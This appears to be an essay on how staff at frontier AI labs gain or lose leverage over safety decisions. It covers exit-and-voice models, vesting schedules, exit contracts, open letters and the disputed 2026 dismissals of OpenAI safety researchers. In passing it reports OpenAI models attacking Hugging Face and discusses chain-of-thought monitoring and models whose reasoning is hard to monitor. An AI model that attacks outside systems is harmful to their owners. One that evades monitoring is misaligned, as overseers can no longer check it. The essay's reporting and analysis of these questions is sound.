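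At a lab, the equivalent of a strong manager is a head of safety who has a say in launches and can allocate compute. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team agreed with its complaints but could not get it the promised chips, which is roughly the weak-manager case. The comparison is limited because a restaurant manager can fix a bad rota within a week, while even a powerful head of safety can't solve alignment on request, and some staff may leave however well the lab treats them.

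### The exit threat

Sometimes information is enough. An executive who wants a safe release and hears that a test was faulty will probably order another one. Pressure matters when executives already know about the problem and would still rather launch. A simple rule describes when the threat of departures should move them. An employer concedes if:

chance of departures × cost of those departures > cost of conceding

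The relevant chance of departures is the increase caused by refusing a request, because some people would leave anyway. In an invented example, refusing a request for more safety testing adds a 30 per cent chance of departures that would cost a lab $200 million. The expected loss is $60 million, so the lab should make a concession that costs $40 million. If the staff were just as angry but easier to replace, so that their departures would cost only $100 million, the expected loss would be $30 million and the lab should refuse.

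*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models this kind of bargaining as a game between a citizen and a government. In a lab's version, executives take away something worth 1 to each side, such as two weeks of testing before a launch. The employee can leave for a payoff of E, stay silent for a payoff of 0, or object, which lowers their payoff by c. If the employee objects, the executives either restore the testing time or ignore the objection. If they ignore it, the employee then decides whether to leave. Keeping the employee is worth L to the executives.

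The solution comes from working backwards:

1. An ignored employee leaves only if E is above 0. Otherwise staying is at least as good, and the executives know it.
2. Executives facing an employee who would leave restore the testing time only if L is above 1, meaning they value the employee more than the two weeks.
3. An employee who expects to succeed objects only if the result, 1 − c, is worth at least as much as leaving.

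Suppose that E is 0.3, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5 (all invented). The employee objects, wins, and ends up with 0.8. If L falls to 0.8, the employee leaves at once because the executives would ignore any objection. If L stays at 1.5 but a rival's offer raises E to 0.9, the employee also leaves at once, even though the executives would have given way to an objection. These two departures look identical from outside.

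Clark and colleagues conclude that people have influence only if they can credibly threaten to leave and the other side depends on them. They add that we can infer little about this dependence from people's silence. Executives may depend heavily on staff who stay quiet and still ignore them if those staff have nowhere else to go.

The game treats leaving as an escape, which it isn't for safety-minded staff. An employee who also believes that things would get worse without them has a lower payoff from leaving (E), possibly below 0. Executives who recognise such an employee can safely ignore them, however much the executives would miss them if they left.

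### When staff organise

One researcher's departure rarely costs a lab $200 million, so most exit threats that matter are collective. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats voice mainly as organising to bargain with the leaders. Policy ranges from 0, the leaders' ideal, to 1, the members' ideal. If the members leave, they get q<sub>C</sub> and the leaders get q<sub>L</sub>, which add up to less than 1, so both sides lose something by parting.

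Leaders facing unorganised members offer just enough to stop them leaving, which is q<sub>C</sub>. Members can organise at a cost w. They then split the gains from staying together equally with the leaders, which gives a policy of (1 + q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) / 2. Organising is therefore worthwhile only if w is less than (1 − q<sub>C</sub> − q<sub>L</sub>) / 2. The table applies these formulas to a lab, with invented values.

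| Situation | Value of leaving to staff | Value to leaders if staff leave | Policy if unorganised | Policy if organised | Gain from organising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Staff get better outside offers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Leaders can replace staff more easily | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Better outside offers improve the policy whether or not the staff organise, but they halve the gain from organising. This is how Gehlbach reconciles Hirschman's claims that the possibility of exit strengthens people who have already organised and makes others less likely to start. Suppose organising is worthwhile only if it gains staff more than 0.15. Staff then organise in the starting case, and the policy is 0.4. With better outside offers they don't organise, but the policy is still 0.4. If they instead become easier to replace, they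 stop organising and the policy drops to 0.2.

Gehlbach's model also implies that leaders always gain by making voice harder, but not always by making exit harder. Members who can't easily leave settle for less, but they are also more likely to organise. East Germany's government encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while it suppressed dissent at home. A lab whose executives wished critics well in their next jobs could be doing a milder version of the same thing, perhaps without meaning to.

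In both models, leaders lose whatever members gain. This leaves out the executive who would change course if someone explained the danger, and Gehlbach lists such private information among his omissions. He also assumes that members organise whenever it would benefit them. In practice, each researcher can leave the risk of organising to others, since a safer lab benefits everyone, including those who took no part.

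### Automated research and the exit threat

AI researchers have had unusual leverage because so few people can do their jobs. Brookings' *Researchers united* suggested that they may be the most powerful workforce in modern history, and reported that lab executives privately agree. Axios noted that departures can interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. Labs also repeatedly pay for the same small group of people.

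The labs are trying to automate their researchers' work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how using AI systems inside a company could steadily reduce its reliance on human researchers, leaving them less involved and less able to provide oversight. In July 2026, Anthropic researcher Alex Cloud described going within a year from writing code to giving high-level instructions to Claude, the company's model, which then runs the experiments.

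In the simplified rule, automation reduces the cost of departures, so it could affect a real lab as the fall from $200 million to $100 million affected the invented one. In Gehlbach's model, automation corresponds to the last row of the table, so staff could lose both their bargaining power and their reason to organise. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that researchers who succeed in making themselves obsolete will lose their leverage first, and everyone else later.

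Threatening to leave may stop working for safety researchers sooner than for their colleagues. *AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threat works only while a lab can't fill the gap by other means. It estimated that safety talent would stay scarce for perhaps 12 to 18 months. The essay also considers whether labs fund safety research mainly to keep star researchers on other teams happy. If so, safety staff have relied on the risk that those researchers would leave, and will lose that leverage once those researchers become replaceable too.

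For a while, automation could instead give the remaining staff great leverage. If ten people direct an automated research programme that once needed 500, losing three of them might be a disaster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks on them. Whether any of them would be safety-minded depends on whom the lab keeps.

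### The threat to leave OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's staff have shown how powerful a collective threat to leave can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Every term in the rule favoured the staff. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them, and their departure would have left OpenAI with almost nothing. Their demand was easy to understand, and the list of names supporting it grew by the hour, so nobody had to resign alone.

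But the staff used this leverage to restore a chief executive, without attaching any safety condition. Some may have thought that saving the company was the safest outcome. Still, the board was an internal check, able in principle to overrule the chief executive on safety, and the staff's threat broke it up. Later chief executives and directors at any lab could conclude that a board that acts without the staff's support risks being broken up too.

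The same power can discourage caution. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* notes that a pause would mostly affect the researchers who make models more capable. They often have the highest status and the longest records at the company, and they could persuade others to leave with them. In the invented example, suppose that extra testing costs $40 million directly and creates a 10 per cent chance of losing capabilities researchers worth $500 million. Conceding then has an expected cost of $90 million, more than the $60 million the lab risks by refusing, so the lab does better to refuse even though the safety-minded staff's threat is credible.

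Staff who make safety demands also rarely have the advantages that staff had in 2023. Colleagues disagree about how much testing is enough, and no rival has offered to hire everyone who wants more.

### The letter on military use, February 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

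The signers thought the government was playing on each company's fear that its rivals would agree to the demands. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they argued that this could work only while the companies didn't know one another's positions, and they meant the letter to change that. Gehlbach raises a similar point about East Germany, where people may have stayed quiet partly because they couldn't tell how many of their neighbours were equally unhappy.

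Support for the open letter grew quickly. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By 28 February there were 573 and 93, according to the small site Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total later approached 1,000. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

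Hours after Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected (Fortune, 2026). In April, more than 560 Google employees, over 20 of them directors, vice-presidents or senior DeepMind researchers, asked the company's chief executive to refuse all classified work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, they argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without employees' knowledge. Such secrecy would prevent voice, because employees can't object to uses they don't know about. Google signed a contract with the Pentagon despite the letter.

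Google's staff had done better in 2018, when thousands protested against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. The company let the contract expire and published AI principles. Conceding was probably less risky then, since Google was giving up one contract, whereas a refusal in 2026 risked the treatment that Anthropic had just received. The later signers were also fewer, and their letter asked for a refusal without saying that they would leave otherwise, so executives had little reason to expect mass departures.

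The campaign may still have made the next one easier. Employees of rival labs later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise, which Obsolete called a first for a frontier AI company. In Gehlbach's model, a union makes organising easier, so staff who were not quite willing to bargain before might start to.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

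*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest collective statement by lab staff about catastrophic risk, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The signers wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

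The workers did not ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), 1,273 on 30 July (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Most of the names were there at the start, so the organisers had clearly gathered them before going public. Gathering names beforehand spares people from having to go first, which is the worst part of speaking up.

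A copy of the first day's list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Korbak and colleagues later put OpenAI's total at 394. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names from the public, even though the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI had signed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quoted estimates of the share of each lab's workforce that had signed, based on LinkedIn headcounts. On the first evening, the shares were 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the list of Google signers includes people from other parts of the company. On the same headcount, 394 signers would be just under 4 per cent of OpenAI's staff. These shares are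 small for a threat to leave, but senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

About four times as many OpenAI employees signed in July as had signed the letter on military use by 28 February. Part of the reason must be the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed many people at the labs. But the employees who signed in February were opposing a deal their company was about to make, while those who signed in July were joining their own chief scientist.

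The statement's wording also helped it attract signers with different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Both could support building tools that nobody had yet agreed to use. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" a threat to civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous, but thought a blunter text would have lost too many signers. Some people were blunter in the comments, including Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic, who called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them.

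### What management's support shows

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement almost immediately. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition outright and noted that it had already identified the need for such tools in research published in June.

Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, before the petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so its executives were endorsing wording they had influenced. Neither company's endorsement is therefore good evidence that staff forced it to concede.

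The request also required very little of the labs. It was addressed to the government, set no deadline, and didn't oblige any company to give up a model or a chip. When labs have to concede almost nothing, the rule predicts that they will agree even if nobody would leave. A coordinated slowdown might even suit executives, because the alternatives are to keep racing or to stop alone and let less cautious rivals overtake them.

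That is not a good reason to dismiss the statement, because staff may have persuaded executives earlier, in private. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, had coined the term "pacing" in this sense, according to Korbak and colleagues, and by the end of July Altman was using the word in public. If executives adopted the idea from employees, voice succeeded without a threat to leave. It is hard to know how much credit the employees deserve, because the attack on Hugging Face may also have influenced Altman, who described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

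Staff also learned how many colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. Knowing this may have helped in September, when insiders publicly backed Jacob Coxon, since both Coxon and Evan Hubinger, his most prominent supporter, had signed in July.

The effect on government is harder to find. A week after the request appeared, Gottheimer became one of the congressmen to support it (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). But he also cited the recent hacking incidents, and by December Congress had passed no law to create the tools.

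A request that is harder for the labs to grant would better test the staff's influence. Schulman wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. In September the sponsors of state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on their own pacing framework (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). A few days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signer, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Executives who acted on that view would have to delay models they had planned to sell. If they refused, the 394 signers at OpenAI would have to decide whether to threaten to leave, as most of the company's staff had done for Altman.

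## Pay, contracts and dismissal: the costs of leaving and of speaking

Lab researchers who resign give up what they would have gained by staying, mainly company shares. Speaking up carries a separate risk, because the lab might respond with anything from passing them over for promotion to dismissing them. That risk can continue after the job ends if they have signed a contract that forbids criticism.

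Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the shares their company has promised them. A grant typically vests over four years, often with an initial waiting period, called a cliff, during which nothing vests. Employees who resign or are dismissed before a vesting date normally forfeit the shares due on it. Unvested shares therefore make it more expensive to leave and, because an objection can lead to dismissal, riskier to object.

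Speaking can also harm staff in ways unrelated to their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what its researchers could publish about the risks of AGI. A researcher whose paper they hold up loses months of work and some professional credit.

### Two months before and two months after

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher earns $600,000 a year in shares, which vest on a single date each year. A rival offers the same pay from the first day, so moving would cost the researcher only the shares earned since the last vesting date. The researcher is also considering objecting to a launch, which would raise the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points.

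| | Two months before the date | Two months after the date |
|---|---|---|
| Months worked towards the next vesting | 10 | 2 |
| Loss from leaving now | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss from objecting | $50,000 | $10,000 |

If the researcher is willing to accept an expected loss of up to $30,000 to object to the launch, they would object two months after the vesting date but not two months before it, even if the launch were equally dangerous. Their threat to quit is also weaker before the date, because an executive who knows the vesting schedule can assume that hardly anyone will give up half a million dollars they could secure by waiting eight weeks.

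If the same shares vested monthly, the researcher would never have more than $50,000 at stake, and the expected cost of objecting would be at most $5,000. A lab could therefore greatly reduce the financial risk of dissent without changing anyone's total pay.

The example assumes that the rival can match the researcher's pay, which may be impossible if the share price has risen sharply. Labs usually set the number of shares in a grant using the share price when the employee joins. If the price then rises fivefold, each remaining year of the grant is worth five times what the lab intended to pay. By leaving, the researcher would lose several years of stock at the higher price, not just a few months' worth.

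Anthropic's investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By September 2026, its share sale was expected to value it at about 30 times as much, although each old share would have gained somewhat less because the company had issued new ones since. Few other employers could match the value of the unvested part of a grant from early 2025.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that unvested pay mostly delays departures. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied firms that gave large grants of stock options to employees below the executive level. Turnover fell at first, but a rise in the third year offset about all of that fall. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) examined more than 700 firms that brought forward the vesting of options to avoid an accounting charge. The share of chief executives leaving voluntarily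 rose from 6 to 19 per cent. Because the firms acted for accounting reasons, the earlier vesting probably caused much of the increase.

Neither study recorded whether people spoke up while they waited to leave. But in a study by Burris and colleagues, restaurant managers who intended to leave spoke up less, so a disillusioned researcher whom a lab pays to stay another year may keep quiet during that year.

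### Share sales and stock-market listings

OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year for their first shares. It cut the wait to six months in 2025, and that December the Wall Street Journal reported that it was ending the wait altogether, partly so that new employees could take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any shares. The company presumably meant bold projects, but the change also protects a newcomer who criticises a launch. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in 2026, which is why Jacob Coxon left the company with no shares in it.

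Retention bonuses, by contrast, give safety staff more to lose by leaving or being dismissed. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, including some who worked on safety. The money would vest quarterly over two years. OpenAI introduced the bonuses while Meta was trying to hire away its staff, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant to quiet anyone.

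Employees of a private company usually need its permission to sell their shares. Labs occasionally let staff sell shares to investors or back to the company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. When Anthropic bought back shares earlier that year, it reportedly accepted only people who had worked there for at least two years and let each sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million.

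A company that decides who may sell its shares can penalise a critic whose shares have already vested. CNBC reported in 2024 that OpenAI's rules had allowed former employees to sell less than current ones, and the company then promised to treat both groups alike. Even a small chance of being excluded from the next sale could matter to someone whose wealth is almost entirely in one company's shares.

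A stock-market listing removes most of that power. Once any lock-up period ends (often about six months), employees can sell their vested shares to anyone, whatever they have said about the company. Some will have enough money never to need another job, which makes it easier both to leave and to speak out. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) found that skilled inventors were more likely to leave firms that listed than firms that filed to list and then withdrew.

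Anthropic and OpenAI both spent part of 2026 preparing to list. During that time, a dismissed employee stood to lose unvested shares just as they were about to become valuable and easy to sell. Employees who criticised their company could also reduce the value of their own shares. A listing therefore probably discourages dissent until it happens and makes dissent easier afterwards, at least for long-serving staff. People who join later start with a new unvested grant and are no freer to dissent than staff were before the listing.

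### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they already owned, if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement or signed and then broke it. The agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. OpenAI could make this threat until May 2024.

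Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, according to Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). He put it at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly what he had given up, which helped to expose the agreements.

Sam Altman replied the day after Piper's article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document, that he hadn't known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which showed that company documents from April 2023, bearing Altman's signature, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. OpenAI had given some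 departing employees only seven days to sign complicated documents.

Altman may not have known about the clause despite his signature, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. But the signature makes his explanation less reassuring, because it means he could approve a term affecting every departing employee without noticing it.

OpenAI reversed the policy within a week of the first article. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Kokotajlo could keep the equity he had expected to lose.

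The threat had worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, since most people would rather sign than find out whether the company was bluffing. It also made the public record misleading, because before May 2024 outsiders couldn't know that former OpenAI employees were not free to speak. Some of them presumably had nothing critical to say, but outsiders couldn't infer that from their silence.

One person's refusal freed many others, but this depended on luck and timing. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had just announced their departures, so journalists were already asking why people were leaving OpenAI and saying so little about it.

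### What contracts restrict now

After the reversal, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Anthropic made a similar change. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements, but was dropping them because they conflicted with its mission. He added that people who had already signed were free to disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

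These promises cover standard paperwork. A lab can still negotiate a private settlement with an employee it dismisses, and outsiders could not easily learn its terms.

Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some staff there were barred from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, while Google went on paying them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such clauses. They weaken a threat to leave, though they don't stop anyone from criticising Google. A safety researcher who wants to continue the same work at a rival lab may have to wait while several generations of models come out.

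Every lab still requires confidentiality, which is different from non-disparagement. Former employees can say that the lab is reckless but may be unable to disclose the test result that convinced them. This leaves them freer to give vague warnings, which outsiders find easiest to dismiss, than specific ones that outsiders could check. Critics complained that Coxon had given no details. His contract may have limited what he could disclose, although he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

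### The dismissals of October 2026

The most serious dispute over the consequences of speaking out since the exit agreements ended is about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said then that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety bodies and described on X what OpenAI had told them.

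**Tomek Korbak** worked on whether people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In an account quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.

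**Mikita Balesni** tested models for misalignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. According to NPR, he stated that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The letter says he consulted his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives.

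**Jasmine Wang** helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and later asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

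OpenAI rejects the conclusion the three researchers draw from this. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News reported that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

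In their letter, the researchers also deny two rumours that they say OpenAI never raised with them directly. One was that they were the source of a September article in The Information about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. The other was that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

More details emerged later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose staff OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the Hugging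 Face attack.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would want them, but many people who work in AI or computer security use them routinely. How much they should count depends on how many of the researchers' innocent colleagues also used them, and OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Automatic deletion may also have erased messages that could have cleared the three researchers.

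On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to Constantin. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. Their letter said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack, and were told that testing had to move fast to keep models on schedule.

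By the end of October OpenAI had not said publicly which policies the three had broken, which information it thought they had mishandled, or whether any harm followed. It also had not said whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. The researchers' letter doesn't mention what happened to their shares.

Much of what the two sides say could be true at once. If OpenAI had a written rule against sharing certain material, staff working with evaluators often ignored it because the work required speed, and the company then enforced it against these three researchers, they would have violated a policy while following normal practice. Comparing their treatment with that of colleagues would help show whether the company used the rule as a pretext. If people who shared similar material for commercial reasons received only a warning, the researchers' account would look much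 stronger.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Izmailov was working on reasoning and had also spent time on safety.

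Aschenbrenner later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He had previously given the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were too weak, and said human resources formally warned him over it. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason he was dismissed rather than warned again. The company told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

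The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in January for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic material. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

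In these cases, OpenAI gives a general reason and denies any link to the employee's objections, the employee disputes the reason, and the documents that could settle the matter stay inside the company. Aschenbrenner and Korbak both say they were told the decisive reason in a conversation, which outsiders cannot check.

The number of disputed or unexplained dismissals, six in under three years, can't show whether OpenAI retaliates against critics, because chance could produce several. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, dismisses 0.5 per cent of them each year for misconduct, and has known critics in a tenth of its jobs (all invented figures). It would dismiss two critics a year on average even if it never punished criticism. The three researchers dismissed in October also count as closer to one event than three, since OpenAI appears to have investigated them together.

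### How one dismissal can silence other people

Colleagues have to decide how to behave without knowing which account is right. Wang wrote that those still at OpenAI had received a clear message that they "could be next, without being told why" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Colleagues can draw the same conclusion even from a justified dismissal if nobody explains it.

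Suppose safety staff have five ordinary kinds of contact with outside evaluators, and the company forbids one of them and dismisses people for it half the time. If the company says which one, staff can avoid it and safely continue the other four. If it doesn't, each of the five appears to carry a 10 per cent risk of dismissal. For the researcher two months from a vesting date, that is an expected loss of $50,000 per contact, and staff may stop all five kinds, when a precise rule would have stopped only one.

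Psychological safety is a shared belief that people can take risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision, without suffering for it. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and teams that did these things tended to perform better.

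If frightened safety staff stopped reporting problems, a lab's internal figures would show fewer problems, and its executives could easily miss the damage. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found that those with better-rated nurse managers had more recorded drug errors. Nurses in those units were probably more willing to report them.

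Stories about dismissed colleagues can keep people quiet for a long time. James Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), and about half felt it was unsafe to speak up. Some repeated stories of a person who had said something critical in public and then suddenly disappeared from the company. Whether or not these stories were accurate, they discouraged employees from speaking up. The risk was personal and immediate while the benefit to the organisation was uncertain, so employees mostly chose to protect themselves.

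How colleagues react also depends on whether they identify with the person who has gone. Joel Brockner and colleagues (1987), in *Survivors' Reactions to Layoffs*, found that employees who kept their jobs responded worst when they felt close to laid-off colleagues and thought the company had treated those colleagues badly. Redundancy differs from dismissal for misconduct because it carries no suspicion of wrongdoing. But safety researchers at OpenAI knew the three well enough to judge the accusations for themselves, and had also seen how abruptly the company removed them.

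Fear only partly explains why employees stay silent. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85 per cent of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Interviewees mentioned worry about being seen as troublemakers more often than worry about punishment, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. In *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that psychological safety was more closely linked to how much people held back, while a sense of influence was more closely linked to how much they spoke up.

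If that holds at labs, OpenAI's assurance that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns could reduce fear, provided staff believe it. To get them to speak, the company would also need to show that objections change decisions. The two employees who reportedly warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack may have felt safe enough to speak, but executives went ahead anyway.

Nobody has published a measure of how OpenAI's staff behaved before and after the dismissals. The best evidence of a chilling effect is the researchers' report of how former colleagues felt, and the researchers have an interest in the outcome. The studies of other workplaces make the claim plausible, but most rely on people's accounts of their own silence and can't show how large the effect would be at a lab.

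### A lab's need to keep secrets

Even so, a lab need not tolerate leaks. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about its AI technology while secretly working for companies in China. Shortly before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, police arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. A company facing such risks has good reason to investigate unexplained contact with outsiders, even by people with admirable motives.

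Secrecy also serves safety. If a design that makes models more capable leaks, rivals can copy it, and some of them may be less careful. A thief who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without its owner's safeguards. Aschenbrenner argued for tighter security in his memo to the board largely for this reason. Korbak and colleagues complain that the article in The Information undermined their attempt to get labs to agree on limits on models that nobody can monitor. The leak, whoever was responsible, seems to have set back safety, though some people might suppose it was meant to help.

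Safety staff pose a particular security risk because their work gives them wide access and requires them to talk to outsiders. A lab that can't trust them to keep secrets is likely to restrict their access and their outside contacts, and may become less willing to let outside auditors in. Some dismissals for careless handling of secrets could therefore protect the outside scrutiny that safety-minded staff want.

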